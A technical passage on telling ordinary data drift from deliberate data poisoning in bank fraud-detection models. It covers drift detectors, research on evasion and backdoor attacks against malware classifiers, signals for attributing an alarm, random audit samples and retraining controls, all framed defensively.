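Combining detectors helps because a drift goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. If the firm adds a detector with ten-day windows to the one with seven-day windows, a pattern has to repeat every seven days and every ten to escape both, and only patterns that repeat every day do so. If the firm instead combines a comparison of neighbouring windows with a comparison against all earlier data, a pattern has to repeat and also become constant to go unnoticed. Only data that never change do both, so in theory this combination misses no drift.

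Hinder and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with MMD, using 500 streams of 1,000 points for each setting. When the pattern repeated once per window, comparing neighbouring windows missed it, but comparing against all earlier data detected it almost every time. When the data changed only during the initial period, the results were reversed. Results in one of the other settings did not match the theory, and real data are noisier than the theory assumes, so combining the two comparisons reduces the number of missed changes but does not eliminate them.

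The blind spots can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand changes between weekdays and weekends. With one-day windows they mostly detected the weekends, but with one-week windows they avoided this and mainly detected the leak. A fraud team can use seven-day windows to avoid a false alarm every Saturday, as long as another detector covers patterns that repeat weekly.

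### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Another kind of detector examines individual cases and passes the most unusual ones to a person. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied two of these detectors, CADE and Transcendent, alongside a malware classifier. An attack succeeded only if a malicious program got past the classifier and stayed out of the 500 most unusual programs, which analysts would inspect.

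When the attacker faced only the classifier, larger changes to the malicious programs generally worked better. On a dataset of Windows programs, the attack's success rate rose from about 78% with small changes to between 96% and 100% with large ones. But when CADE was also in use, larger changes sometimes made the attack less successful, because they produced programs unlike any in the training data.

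The attacker planted harmless programs that contained a hidden trigger, so that the retrained classifier would accept malicious programs with the same trigger. This worked against the classifier alone in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and on the model the attacker used to prepare the trigger. When the defender also used an autoencoder-based detector, adding more poison sometimes lowered the success rate.

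An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each program into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. To reconstruct many similar poisoned programs, the network has to keep them apart from one another, and Yang and colleagues found that it often did this by moving them away from the ordinary harmless programs. Malicious programs with the trigger moved with them and looked more unusual. This effect comes from the autoencoder's design, so other drift detectors won't necessarily become safer as an attacker adds more poison. In the evasion tests, the attacks did much better against a version of Transcendent that used an ordinary neural network instead of an autoencoder.

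The most useful finding for fraud teams is that a separate detector can still flag a change that fools the classifier. A very large transfer might get past a poisoned fraud model and still stand out from the customer's history. But fraudsters can imitate the victim's transfers, and at the Italian bank the simulated attacker with full knowledge defeated even the system designed to detect unusual transfers.

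The malware defenders also had two advantages that banks lack. Analysts could inspect 500 of about 6,200 new programs (8%) in one dataset and 500 of 4,100 (12%) in the other. No fraud team can check that share of its transactions. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every program added to the training set was correctly labeled, so the attacker could not benefit from default labels.

### Choosing a set of alarms

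A fraud team will probably want at least one alarm that needs labels and one that doesn't, and should run them on small segments as well as on the whole bank. But testing 20 features daily in each of 50 segments means 1,000 tests a day, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team can expect 50 false alarms daily.

To get only one false alarm a week, the team would have to lower each test's chance of a false alarm to one in 7,000. For a segment with 100 transfers in each period, this raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit from 19 percentage points to 31. The team may do better to monitor only the segments where an accepted fraud would cost the most.

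| Alarm | Needs labels? | Speed | Main blind spots | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM on all decisions | Yes | Label delay, then possibly a very long wait | Rare missed frauds; undisputed frauds | Detecting a general failure of the model |
| DDM on frauds only | Yes | Label delay, then a few dozen frauds | Undisputed frauds; false disputes can set it off | Detecting a fall in recall |
| ADWIN | Yes | Label delay, or days with investigators' feedback | Small changes in rare errors | Tracking how many alerts are false |
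| PSI | No | Daily or weekly | Combinations of features; small groups of planted transactions | Routine checks of each feature in large samples |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | No | Daily or weekly | Combinations of features; modest changes in small samples | Numerical features such as amounts |
| MMD | No | Daily or weekly, with heavy computation | Planted transactions that are a tiny share of the data | Combinations of features within a segment |
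| Score monitoring | No | Immediate | Frauds the model has learned to accept; shifts caused by updates | Sudden changes in the number of alerts |
| Detector for unusual single cases | Often for training, not for scoring | Immediate | Frauds that imitate the customer's habits | Choosing extra cases for investigators |

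## Deciding whether a change is drift or attack

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but not why. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that standard detectors cannot distinguish real drift from drift that an attacker has simulated. *Online AutoML* (2026) examined attacks on network data from connected devices and found no clear overlap between the alarms from the drift detector EDDM and the records whose labels the attacker had flipped. A fraud team therefore needs other evidence before it treats an alarm as an attack or dismisses it as market movement.

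### Why speed is a poor guide

*AI Data Security* says that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a quick and large effect (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued this guidance in May 2025 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

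For fraud models, this rule can mistake drift for an attack and an attack for drift. The Elliptic data changed abruptly when the dark market closed, though there was no attack. A patient attacker who lowers the recorded fraud rate of a segment by half a percentage point a week needs 20 weeks to bring it from 30% to 20%, and by the agencies' rule this would look like drift the whole time. Attackers can also learn from the guidance that it is safer to go slowly.

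The guidance itself lists an abrupt cause of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. A payment firm would have the same problem if a supplier started sending amounts in cents instead of euros. These faults are quick to check for, so the team should rule them out first by comparing stored fields with the raw messages and reviewing recent software releases. The rule probably works better for direct tampering, such as an intruder relabelling thousands of records overnight.

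### Where the change comes from and whom it helps

A market shock usually affects many unrelated customers, while an attacker has a limited number of accounts, devices, shops and recipients. To measure this concentration, the team groups accounts that share a device, address or recipient, then works out the share *s* of the extra transactions that each group supplied. The effective number of sources is

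1 / Σ *s*²,

where the sum runs over all groups. If 50 extra transfers come from 50 separate groups, the result is 50. If four groups supply ten each and ten others supply one each, it is about 6.

In the simulated thefts at the Italian bank, all the accepted frauds came from 30 accounts. The victims were otherwise unconnected, so only a shared recipient or device could have linked them. The bank's classifiers would not have detected such a link, because Paladini and colleagues computed the aggregated features separately for each customer. If ten customers paid the same new recipient on one day, the features would show ten unrelated payments. A team deciding whether a change is drift or attack therefore has to look for links across customers itself.

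Concentration can also have an innocent cause. A popular new shop or a service that runs AI shopping agents may supply most of the extra transactions in a segment. Conversely, an attacker who buys accounts and gives each its own device and address will look like many unrelated customers.

Another useful question is whether the change lowers scores mainly where fraud would pay. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* describes adversarial drift as dependent on the deployed classifier, unlike ordinary drift, which has no particular reason to follow the model's weak points. The team can score one fixed set of past transactions with the model before and after an update, then calculate

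average fall in score where fraud pays − average fall in score elsewhere.

Fraud pays best on large transfers that arrive quickly and are hard to reverse. If the average score of late transfers to new foreign accounts falls from 30% to 20%, while other scores fall by an average of 0.2 percentage points, the transfers' average has fallen by 9.8 points more. Ordinary drift should be more likely than an attack to move scores both up and down, including for payments worthless to a thief.

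This signal is least reliable in a crypto crash, when honest customers may behave like thieves. A model that learns to accept this behavior will lower its scores for the same transfers a thief would make. The signal also misses attacks that raise scores, such as false disputes against a competitor's shop.

### Comparing the updated model with a frozen one

A frozen reference model is an earlier version of the classifier that the firm keeps unchanged. The team runs both it and the updated model on the same recent transactions and looks for transactions where their outputs differ.

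The closest test of this idea is on images. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, studied the attack by Pang and colleagues that first makes a model fragile and then causes a sudden collapse. They measured how far the current model's output for each image differed from that of an earlier version. For a fraud model with two possible answers, their measure would be

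*D* = *p* · ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) · ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the frozen model's fraud probability and *q* the updated model's. Clean and poisoned images were hard to separate using the current model alone, but much easier to separate when the comparison went back 20 rounds of training. The poisoned images also reacted more strongly to the choice of earlier model than honest images from a quite different source, photographs of house numbers.

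This result probably does not carry over to fraud. The attacker in the experiment calculated each poisoned image to exploit the current model, which is why an older model reacted differently. A fraudster who relies on default labels sends ordinary-looking transfers that are not designed to exploit a particular model. The measure also does not show whether the score rose or fell. *D* is 0.028 if the score falls from 30% to 20%, and 0.026 if it rises from 20% to 30%. A fraud team should therefore also record the direction of the change.

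When the updated and frozen models disagree about a segment, the updated model is right if fraud there has really fallen, and the frozen model is right if undisputed frauds have lowered the recorded rate. The disagreement alone does not show which has happened.

The models may also agree when both are wrong, because both receive the victim's distorted features. In the earlier example, the second fraud of €611 was four times the customer's inflated average, but about five times the average of the verified transfers. The team can detect this damage by running the frozen model twice, once with the current features and once with features built from verified transfers.

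*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to raise an alarm only when a change in the data is likely to have hurt performance. The method needs no labels, and the paper tests it on images and health data. A fraud team could use such a method to ignore harmless drift, but the alarm alone would not distinguish real drift from poisoning, because both harm performance.

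*USAD* (2026) addresses the question more directly. Its statistics detected every batch of manipulated images and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of honest batches from a new source. However, the honest shift was mild because the new images closely resembled the old ones. The attack was evasion through small, calculated pixel changes, which have no obvious counterpart in a bank transfer.

### Evidence from labels and from other firms

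Testing the updated and frozen models on recent transactions with checked labels can settle which one is right. The updated model should do better if the market has changed, and worse if wrong labels have skewed it.

Suppose the sample contains 40 frauds, of which the frozen model catches 28 and the updated model catches 20. The team should look at the frauds that only one model caught. If the frozen model alone caught ten and the updated model alone caught two, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the two models were equally good at catching fraud. This is reasonable evidence that the update did harm, although the harm could come from an accidental data error rather than an attack.

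A trusted sample is less useful against an attack with a narrow target. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes a defence called Reject on Negative Impact, which trains a model on trusted data with and without a new example and rejects the example if the two models differ too much. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested this defence on Android malware and found that it missed most attack examples that did little general harm. A fraud team should therefore report results separately for each important segment.

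Later disputes also show whether early labels were right. The team takes all transactions that were labelled legitimate by default on, say, day 15, and counts how many turn out to be fraud by day 60. It must compare groups of the same age, since last week's transactions have had less time to be disputed than last month's. If 5 in 10,000 labels are normally overturned by day 60 and the figure rises to 20 in one segment, the model has been learning from more wrong labels than usual there. The cause could be poisoning or a backlog of investigations.

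This signal can appear in less than two months. When the attacker had limited knowledge of the Italian bank's detector, the median detected fraud came 3 to 16 days after the attack began. A bank that rechecked the victim's earlier transfers after each detection could have found wrong labels within a few weeks of the attack's start. But the signal misses frauds that nobody detects or disputes, and false disputes inflate it.

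Outside data can show whether other firms experienced the same change. The team takes the change in its own data and subtracts either the typical change at similar firms or the change that market prices and trading volumes would predict. The remainder should be small if a market shock caused the change, and larger if someone attacked only that firm.

*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes a related check for federated training that excludes any participant whose data differ too much from the others' in that round. The check is designed to catch both attacks and innocent causes such as labelling errors, so it can identify an unusual participant but not the reason for the difference. Peer comparison also fails when criminals attack several firms at once, or when one firm has launched a new product.

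None of these six signals appears to have a published test on fraud data as a way of distinguishing poisoning from drift.

| Signal | What to compute | Expected under drift | Expected under attack | Main failure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Effective number of linked groups behind the extra transactions | Many | Few | A popular new shop looks like an attack; bought accounts look unrelated | Reasoning |
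| Profitable direction | Fall in scores where fraud pays, minus the fall elsewhere | Small, or scores move both ways | Large | Honest customers may act like thieves in a crash | Reasoning |
| Disagreement with frozen model | Difference between the two models' scores in each segment | Spread across affected segments | Confined to a few segments | Does not show which model is right; both may use distorted profiles | Image data |
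| Trusted sample | Recall and false alarms of both models on checked labels | Updated model does better | Updated model does worse | Too few frauds; narrow attacks | Random checks simulated on fraud data, but not to identify attacks |
| Outside data | Own change minus the change at peers or in the market | Little left over | Much left over | Attacks on several firms; a firm's own new products | A proposal for federated training |
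| Overturned labels | Share of default labels corrected by a fixed age | Near its usual level | Higher in the target segment | Undisputed frauds; backlogs; false disputes | Reasoning |

### Building a trusted sample

Investigators' feedback cannot serve as the trusted sample on its own, because it covers mostly high-scoring transactions. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, argue that an insurer that investigates only the claims with the highest predicted fraud risk may never learn the true risks, and propose adding randomness to the choice. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves a related result for searches of large collections, which is that labels from the selected items cannot show what the selection missed, so someone has to check a random sample of the rest.

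More unlabeled data would not solve the problem either. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this by imagining two worlds in which a firm has the same transactions, scores and past labels. In one world, all the accepted transactions still awaiting a label are honest, and in the other they are all fraudulent. Since the firm sees the same data in both, it cannot know the current risk without assuming a limit on how quickly risk can change, and an attacker may be able to exceed that limit.

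A firm can build the sample in the following way:

1. A program selects accepted transactions at random, with a known probability that does not depend on the fraud score. It keeps the selection secret from customers.
2. An investigator checks each one using evidence that the sender could not easily have supplied. A call to the account holder is useful if a thief may have taken over the account, provided the number was on file before any recent change. If the account itself may belong to a criminal, the investigator needs proof of identity or information about the recipient.
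3. The investigator records "fraud", "legitimate" or "unknown". An unanswered call counts as unknown.
4. The firm keeps at least part of the sample out of training, so that it can test updated models on transactions they have not learned from.

The third step prevents default labels from returning in another form. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) stresses that a recorded "not fraud" may mean that nobody checked the case or that someone checked it and missed the fraud. If *p* is the true fraud rate and checks miss a share *η* of frauds, the recorded rate is (1 − *η*) · *p*. A recorded rate of 20% could mean a true rate of 20% with perfect checks, or 40% with checks that miss half. The formula assumes that every fraud is equally likely to be missed, which would be untrue if an attacker picked inattentive victims.

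Blocked transactions need separate treatment, because nobody disputes them. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) warns that a firm may train later models on its own false alarms. The paper assumes that accepted frauds always come to light, which is too optimistic where victims don't complain. To measure false blocks, a firm can contact a random sample of the blocked customers, or let through a few small payments it would otherwise block and accept the losses.

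The firm also has to protect the trusted sample from attackers. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* warns that defences built on trusted data are particularly vulnerable if an attacker corrupts that data. The firm should let only a few people change the labels and should record every change.

### How many checks are enough?

Random checks can measure fraud, but they don't catch much of it. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that the share of frauds found by random inspection grows in proportion to the share of transactions inspected, so a team that checks 1% of transactions at random will find roughly 1% of the frauds.

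Deng gives a formula for the smallest possible number of checks. If a firm wants to show that the fraud rate among accepted transactions is below *α*, and it finds no fraud at all, it needs at least

*n* = ln(*δ*) / ln(1 − (*α* − *ρ*)),

rounded up. Here *δ* is the chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe group, and *ρ* is an allowance for how much the risk may have risen since the checked transactions took place. The table uses a *δ* of 5% and no allowance. The last column follows from the formula for imperfect checks.

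| Fraud rate to rule out | Checks needed if investigators recognise every fraud | Checks needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A team that can check 100 transactions a day would need its entire capacity for 30 days to complete the 2,995 checks. An allowance of half the limit would double the number of checks to 5,990. If the team instead ran the test in 50 segments and wanted only a 5% chance of clearing any unsafe segment, it would need 6,905 checks in each.

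These are minimums, because a sample usually contains some fraud. One of Deng's examples uses online shopping data and a limit of 2%. The system had 6,643 checked transactions, on average 15 days old, of which 85 (1.3%) were fraudulent. After allowing for chance and for the many cut-off scores it had tested, the system put the upper bound on the fraud rate at 1.9%, just inside the limit. Of the payments it accepted that day, 1.5% were actually fraudulent.

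Deng simulated the checks on three public datasets of fraud or illicit payments. More random checks sometimes reduced the total number of reviews, because good evidence allowed the system to accept more payments without one. On the shopping data, people reviewed 27% of all transactions when random checks covered 5%, 23% when they covered 10%, and 38% when they covered 30%. A team at a large bank that can make only 100 checks a day could review just a far smaller share.

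The allowance for change is the weak point when the market is volatile. In a stress test, a firm that allowed for the true amount of change wrongly cleared an unsafe group up to 4% of the time, compared with up to 61% for a firm that allowed for half that amount.

Checking a random sample of all the bank's transactions would be a slow way to discover an attack. In the first section's example, the classifier accepted 99,500 transactions, including 60 frauds. A thousand random checks of these would find no fraud about 55% of the time, and 30% of the time if the number of missed frauds doubled. The team would need about 15,000 checks to have an 80% chance of noticing the doubling, with about a 4% chance of a false alarm.

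Far fewer checks are enough when other signals point to a particular segment. In the example of late transfers to new foreign accounts, 120 were labelled "legitimate" after the attack, of which 50 were fraudulent. If investigators check ten of the 120 at random and recognise every fraud, the chance of finding none is 0.3%. If they recognise only half of the frauds, it is about 10%. If fraud had really fallen, they would find few or no frauds.

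A firm should therefore spread a small number of checks across all accepted transactions and reserve others for segments it suspects. If it checks one in ten transactions in a risky segment and one in 1,000 elsewhere, each fraud it finds represents about ten frauds in the risky segment and about 1,000 elsewhere, though the second figure will be very uncertain.

The sample will also need frauds from other sources, because at the rate in the example it would take about 66,000 random checks to find the 40 frauds used to compare the two models. Confirmed disputes and investigators' findings can supply most of the 40, but these are frauds that somebody noticed, so a model may do better on them than on frauds in general.

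### Turning signals into odds

To combine its signals, a team can start with the odds that an alarm is an attack and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each signal. This ratio is how often the signal appears in attacks divided by how often it appears in ordinary drift.

The earlier example of a volatile year had one real attack and 49 false alarms, so the starting odds are 1 to 49, or 2%. Suppose an alarm comes with three signals:

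| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Few linked accounts behind the change | 8 | 8 to 49 | 14% |
| Scores fall mainly where fraud pays | 5 | 40 to 49 | 45% |
| No market event that could explain it | 2 | 80 to 49 | 62% |

If there was a market event, the last signal is absent and the probability is 45%. The starting odds matter as much as the signals. In the calm year with one attack and four false alarms, all three signals would give a probability of 95%.

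The 62% and 45% are both too high if the signals are correlated, because multiplying the ratios treats the signals as independent and counts the evidence they share twice. Concentration and profitable direction can have the same innocent cause. For example, if a popular new shop sells gift cards, many of the extra payments go to one merchant, and the updated model lowers its scores for goods that thieves like to buy.

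Treating the two signals as independent can greatly overstate the probability of an attack. Suppose concentration appears in 80% of attacks and 10% of drifts, and profitable direction in 75% of attacks and 15% of drifts, which gives the ratios of 8 and 5. If the signals were independent, both would appear in 60% of attacks and 1.5% of drifts, a ratio of 40. But if half of the drifts that show concentration also show profitable direction, both appear in 5% of drifts. If both still appear in 60% of attacks, the ratio is only 12, and the probability of an attack falls from 62% to 33% without a market event, and from 45% to 20% with one.

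The figure for the case with a market event is too high for another reason. Leaving the signal out treats the event as neutral, but if the absence of an event makes an attack more likely, its presence must make one less likely. Suppose 80% of attacks and 40% of drift alarms happen without a market event, which gives the ratio of 2. Then 20% of attacks and 60% of drift alarms happen during one, which gives a ratio of one third. Even if the other signals were independent, the probability of an attack would be 21% instead of 45%.

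The ratios here are invented, and no firm can look up the real ones. A team can use its past alarms to estimate roughly how often a signal appears in ordinary drift. If five of 50 alarms showed concentration, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, so the ratio of 8 could be anything from about 4 to 24. A team with no known attacks to study has to use simulations to estimate how often the signal appears in attacks, which is the other half of each ratio.

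The result is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding whether the change is drift or an attack. A few random checks may help more than further argument about the ratios. If the probability of an attack is 33% and investigators check ten of the 120 undisputed transfers at random without finding a fraud, the probability of an attack on that scale drops below 5%, even if they would recognise only half of the frauds.

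### When fraudsters use a real market shock

The calculation assumes that an alarm has one cause, but fraudsters can poison the data while the market is really changing. A market event is therefore not evidence against an attack, since an attacker may have waited for it. The team should try to work out how much of the change the event explains.

Suppose late transfers to new foreign accounts jump from 100 to 190 a week during a crypto crash. Similar firms report a typical rise of 50%, so the bank would expect about 150, which leaves 40 unexplained. In the earlier example of a volatile segment, the alarm limit of 75 was too high to catch 40 extra transfers. If comparing with other firms removes enough of the shared movement to cut the standard deviation from 25 to 13, the limit falls to 39, and the 40 transfers just exceed it.

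The bank does not know which 40 of the 190 transfers are unexplained. It can look for recipients, devices and shops whose share of the segment has grown, then draw separate random samples from the transfers linked to them and from the rest. If the frauds are mostly in the first sample, the bank has found a real market change and a probable attack. If they are equally common in both samples, the crash may have attracted many unconnected thieves.

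Peer data can mislead if the same group of criminals is attacking several firms during the crash. Their frauds are then part of the typical rise, so the unexplained remainder will be too small.

### New fraud tactics without intent to poison

Fraudsters also change their methods just to get past the current model, such as by switching from large transfers to small ones. This can produce several of the same signals as poisoning, since the new frauds may come from a few linked accounts and affect one firm more than its peers.

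Some of these changes are a direct response to the model's decisions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this performative drift and proposes an experiment to detect it. The system divides a feature's range into blocks, gives alternating blocks opposite answers, and swaps the answers after a fixed number of cases. If cases become more common wherever they receive a certain answer, the decisions are influencing the data, whereas changes caused by a market shock should not follow the swaps.

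The method usually worked well on artificial data and on two datasets, one about loans and one about water quality, to which the researchers had added the effect it was meant to detect. It failed in every test on credit card data, where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. The method compares groups of 100 cases by default, and most groups of that size would contain no fraud. A bank would also have to block some payments it believes are honest and accept some it believes are fraudulent, which few banks would allow. And since fraudsters respond to the model whether or not they want to poison it, a positive result would not show whether they intended to.

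Whether the labels are correct is a better guide. If fraudsters adopt a new tactic and the bank learns of the frauds, the next update trains on correct labels, and the updated model should do better than the frozen one on the trusted sample. If nobody disputes the frauds, they are labeled legitimate and the updated model does worse. The bank then has to correct those labels, just as it would after deliberate poisoning. Intent still affects what the bank should expect next, because a thief who only wanted a payment accepted has no reason to interfere with the next training set.

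## Controlling what enters training and how fast

While a team investigates an alarm, it has to decide whether to release the next model on schedule. If it waits, the old model will keep missing new kinds of fraud. If it goes ahead, the new model may learn from frauds that carry the default label.

### Weighing a late update against a poisoned one

*When to Retrain* (2026) describes a fraud team whose model's error rate climbs 5% in an afternoon. The team can retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence or keep to next week's scheduled update. Even if it retrains at once, the old model keeps scoring payments until the new one is in service. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the model's mistakes over a chosen period.

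A fraud team has to add the risk of poison. Waiting is worthwhile if

probability of an attack × damage that waiting would prevent > losses from the old model during the wait.

Suppose the old model misses two more frauds a day than an updated one would, averaging €480 each, so waiting a week costs €6,720. If the new data are poisoned, updating immediately would cost €100,000, and waiting a week would avoid half of that because some victims would complain in time. Waiting therefore costs less on average if the probability of an attack is above 13%. In the previous section's example, the probability was 2% after an alarm alone, so the bank should update. It was 33% after two correlated signals with no market event, so the bank should wait. The €100,000 is the least certain figure, because the simulated thefts at the Italian bank do not separate the harm done by retraining from the harm done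 by distorted customer profiles.

The bank can also update the model but leave out new data from the suspect segment, or raise an alert and let a person decide. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compared a system that can retrain, alert or roll back with a simpler policy called Binary. Across 30 runs on one data stream, the three-response system retrained 60 times before the first planted change, and Binary retrained 510 times. Some of this early retraining may have been justified, because the streams also contained real drift.

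There seem to be no public figures for what a late update costs a fraud team in euros, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that a seven-day lag in the training data made a card fraud model worse. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) reports a similar effect in malware detection. The oldest models were typically the worst, and their detection rate was often as much as 15% below that of the most recent ones. Malware and fraud models may age at quite different speeds, so a bank should replay its own past year with updates delayed by a week, a month and two months, and count the frauds each version would have missed.

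### How quickly old data lose weight

A firm also chooses a forgetting rate. Paladini and colleagues gave a transaction that was *t* hours old the weight exp(−*t*/*k*), with *k* set to 4,380 hours, or about six months. If traffic is steady and the history is long, the latest *T* hours carry this share of the total weight:

1 − exp(−*T*/*k*)

The table compares their setting with a *k* of one month. It uses the earlier example, in which a segment has 100 late transfers a week, 30 of them fraudulent, and an attacker adds 50 undisputed frauds every week.

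| | *k* = 4,380 hours | *k* = 730 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a transaction to lose half its weight | About four months | About three weeks |
| Weight of the latest two weeks | 7% | 37% |
| Weight of the latest eight weeks | 26% | 84% |
| Recorded fraud rate after two weeks of attack | 28.9% | 25.3% |
| Recorded fraud rate after eight weeks of attack | 26.5% | 21.1% |
| Weight the planted transfers keep, eight weeks after the attack ends | 74% | 16% |

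Faster forgetting gives recent poisoned data five times the influence but removes it much sooner after the attack stops. Slower forgetting delays the model's response to real changes. If the 50 extra transfers a week were legitimate, the true fraud rate would be 20%, but after eight weeks the rate in the slow model's data would still be 26.5%.

A short history weakens the protection. The Italian bank's data covered only about 18 weeks, so by the end the latest two weeks carried about 15% of the weight instead of 7%.

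How often a model updates is a separate choice from how quickly it forgets old data. A bank that moves from weekly to daily updates lets poisoned data into training up to six days earlier, but each planted transfer carries the same weight as before. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule is simple and predictable, but that a model with long gaps between updates can miss malware that appears only briefly. Short fraud campaigns presumably cause the same problem. At the Italian bank, though, weekly and fortnightly updates gave similar results under attack for every detector except the neural network.

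It may matter more whether the firm refits the model on its whole history or updates the existing model on new data alone. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers both ways and corrupted one batch of the training data. When the model trained on all batches together, its final accuracy on the other image classes changed by less than one percentage point. When it learned from one batch at a time without access to earlier images, one attack cut its accuracy on earlier classes from 62% to 44%, and on later ones from 64% to 50%.

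Making the step-by-step model change more slowly reduced the harm to later batches but increased the harm to earlier ones. In payments, new batches do not bring entirely new classes, so the difference between step-by-step updating and full retraining would probably be smaller, but a firm that can retrain fully still has a reason to do so.

### Waiting for labels to mature

The simplest admission control is to keep undisputed transactions out of training until they reach a certain age. In the first section's example, the classifier missed 60 frauds. Suppose customers dispute 24 of them within a week, 42 within a month and 48 within two months, and never notice the other 12. With no waiting period, all 60 enter training as legitimate. A one-week wait reduces this to 36, a one-month wait to 18 and a two-month wait to 12. A longer wait won't keep out those last 12, and a patient attacker will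 look for customers who are unlikely to notice fraud.

When new data must wait before it enters training, every legitimate change in customer behavior reaches the training data late by the full waiting period. If the wait is a month and customers start using AI shopping agents in March, those purchases will not appear in the training data until April.

Confirmed frauds already have reliable labels, so a bank can admit them to training without the wait, but it then has to add some checked honest payments from the same period. Otherwise, if the bank launches a payment method and trains a week later, its data might contain five confirmed frauds made with that method and none of the 5,000 honest payments. The model would learn that the method is always fraudulent.

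Fresher labels do not always improve results. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* reports that its system did better on one group of data streams when the label delay was cut to a quarter of its standard length. Removing the delay entirely also helped on those streams, though less, but it made results much worse on the INSECTS benchmark.

Drift detectors also work badly with late labels. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) simulated malware detection with and without a delay of some days in the labels. Adding a drift detector improved detection considerably when there was no delay. When labels were late, models that used drift detectors such as ADWIN caught less malware than models without them, because the data they learned from were already out of date by the time the alarm went off. A bank that deliberately delays its labels should therefore not let a drift alarm automatically discard older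 data.

The waiting period should also cover customer profiles, because a fraudulent transfer that the bank accepts distorts them immediately. But if the bank excludes transfers less than 30 days old, the average in a profile describes how the customer behaved one to two months ago, so someone who has just started paying a builder in instalments will look suspicious for longer.

### Separate models for quick and slow labels

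A bank can train one model on investigators' feedback and another on mature labels, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did. The feedback model can then update every day while the other waits. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes this strategy and recommends updating every classifier as soon as data are available, usually daily. Daily updates suit investigators' feedback better than undisputed payments, whose labels need time to mature.

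Averaging the two scores also limits the damage if only one model learns from poisoned data. If undisputed frauds lower the slow model's estimate for late transfers from 30% to 20%, and the feedback model stays at 30%, the combined estimate falls only to 25%. A growing gap between the two estimates is also a reason to check some transfers.

The feedback model has too few examples to be a strong safeguard on its own. A handful of decoys that investigators wrongly clear could change it more than hundreds of undisputed payments would change the slow model. The feedback model quickly learns legitimate changes in payment patterns that trigger false alarms, because investigators clear those alerts, but changes that trigger no alerts are learned only later, by the slow model.

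### Capping the influence of one account or group

A bank can cap the total weight that one account's transactions, or those of a group of linked accounts, carry in a segment. Suppose the 50 undisputed frauds in the example went to five recipients, ten to each. Without a cap, they would lower the recorded fraud rate from 30% to 20%. If the bank counts each recipient's transfers as at most two, the 50 count as ten, and the rate falls only to 27%. The attacker would then need 25 recipients to bring it down to 20%. This raises the attacker's costs, but an attacker who can buy or open accounts cheaply will still get around the cap.

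The cap has to apply across linked accounts, because a limit on each victim's account would have done nothing against the simulated attacks on the Italian bank. Even the attacker who planted the most frauds sent only about seven from each account in two months. The simulation also chose recipient account numbers at random, so a cap on each recipient would not have taken effect either. Real thieves need accounts to collect the money and probably reuse them more than the simulation did.

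A cap on how many payments to each recipient count in training affects popular new shops most. Hundreds of honest customers pay such a shop, and if the bank counts only a few of their payments, the model will take much longer to learn that the shop is safe. A team can raise the limit for a shop after checking a random sample of its payments.

A bank can limit each transfer's influence on a customer's profile by using the median amount instead of the average. Suppose none of the ten honest transfers in the earlier example, which averaged €120, was above €200. The five growing frauds, from €480 to €1,141, would raise the average to about €342, but the median of all 15 transfers would still be one of the honest amounts, so at most €200. The median could leave the honest range only once there were at least as many planted transfers as honest ones. The profile would be just as slow to reflect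 a real rise in a customer's spending. Nobody appears to have tested this change against the simulated thefts, and most fraud models also use counts and totals, which a median does not protect.

### Rejecting a harmful batch

After applying these limits, the bank can train a candidate model and compare it with the current model on the trusted sample. If the candidate catches clearly less fraud, the bank rejects the new batch and keeps the current model.

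A bank can rely on its test of a model update only if the test data comes from outside the batch it is judging. Pawlak and colleagues found that models trained on a poisoned batch had reasonable accuracy on validation images from the same batch but much lower accuracy on clean images. A bank that tests its update on yesterday's default labels would have the same problem.

The bank should compare the candidate model with yesterday's model and with one from several months ago. If each daily update lowers recall by a tenth of a percentage point, no single day's comparison will reveal the decline, but after 100 days recall will have fallen by ten points. Hu and Duan's check of each batch against the previous one misses gradual changes for the same reason.

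Frequent tests produce false rejections. If a harmless update has a 4% chance of failing, a bank that updates daily will reject about 15 good updates a year. The bank will also reject legitimate updates if the trusted sample is too old, since a model that has correctly adapted to a new market may do worse on frauds from the old one. A general trusted sample will miss an attack confined to a small segment.

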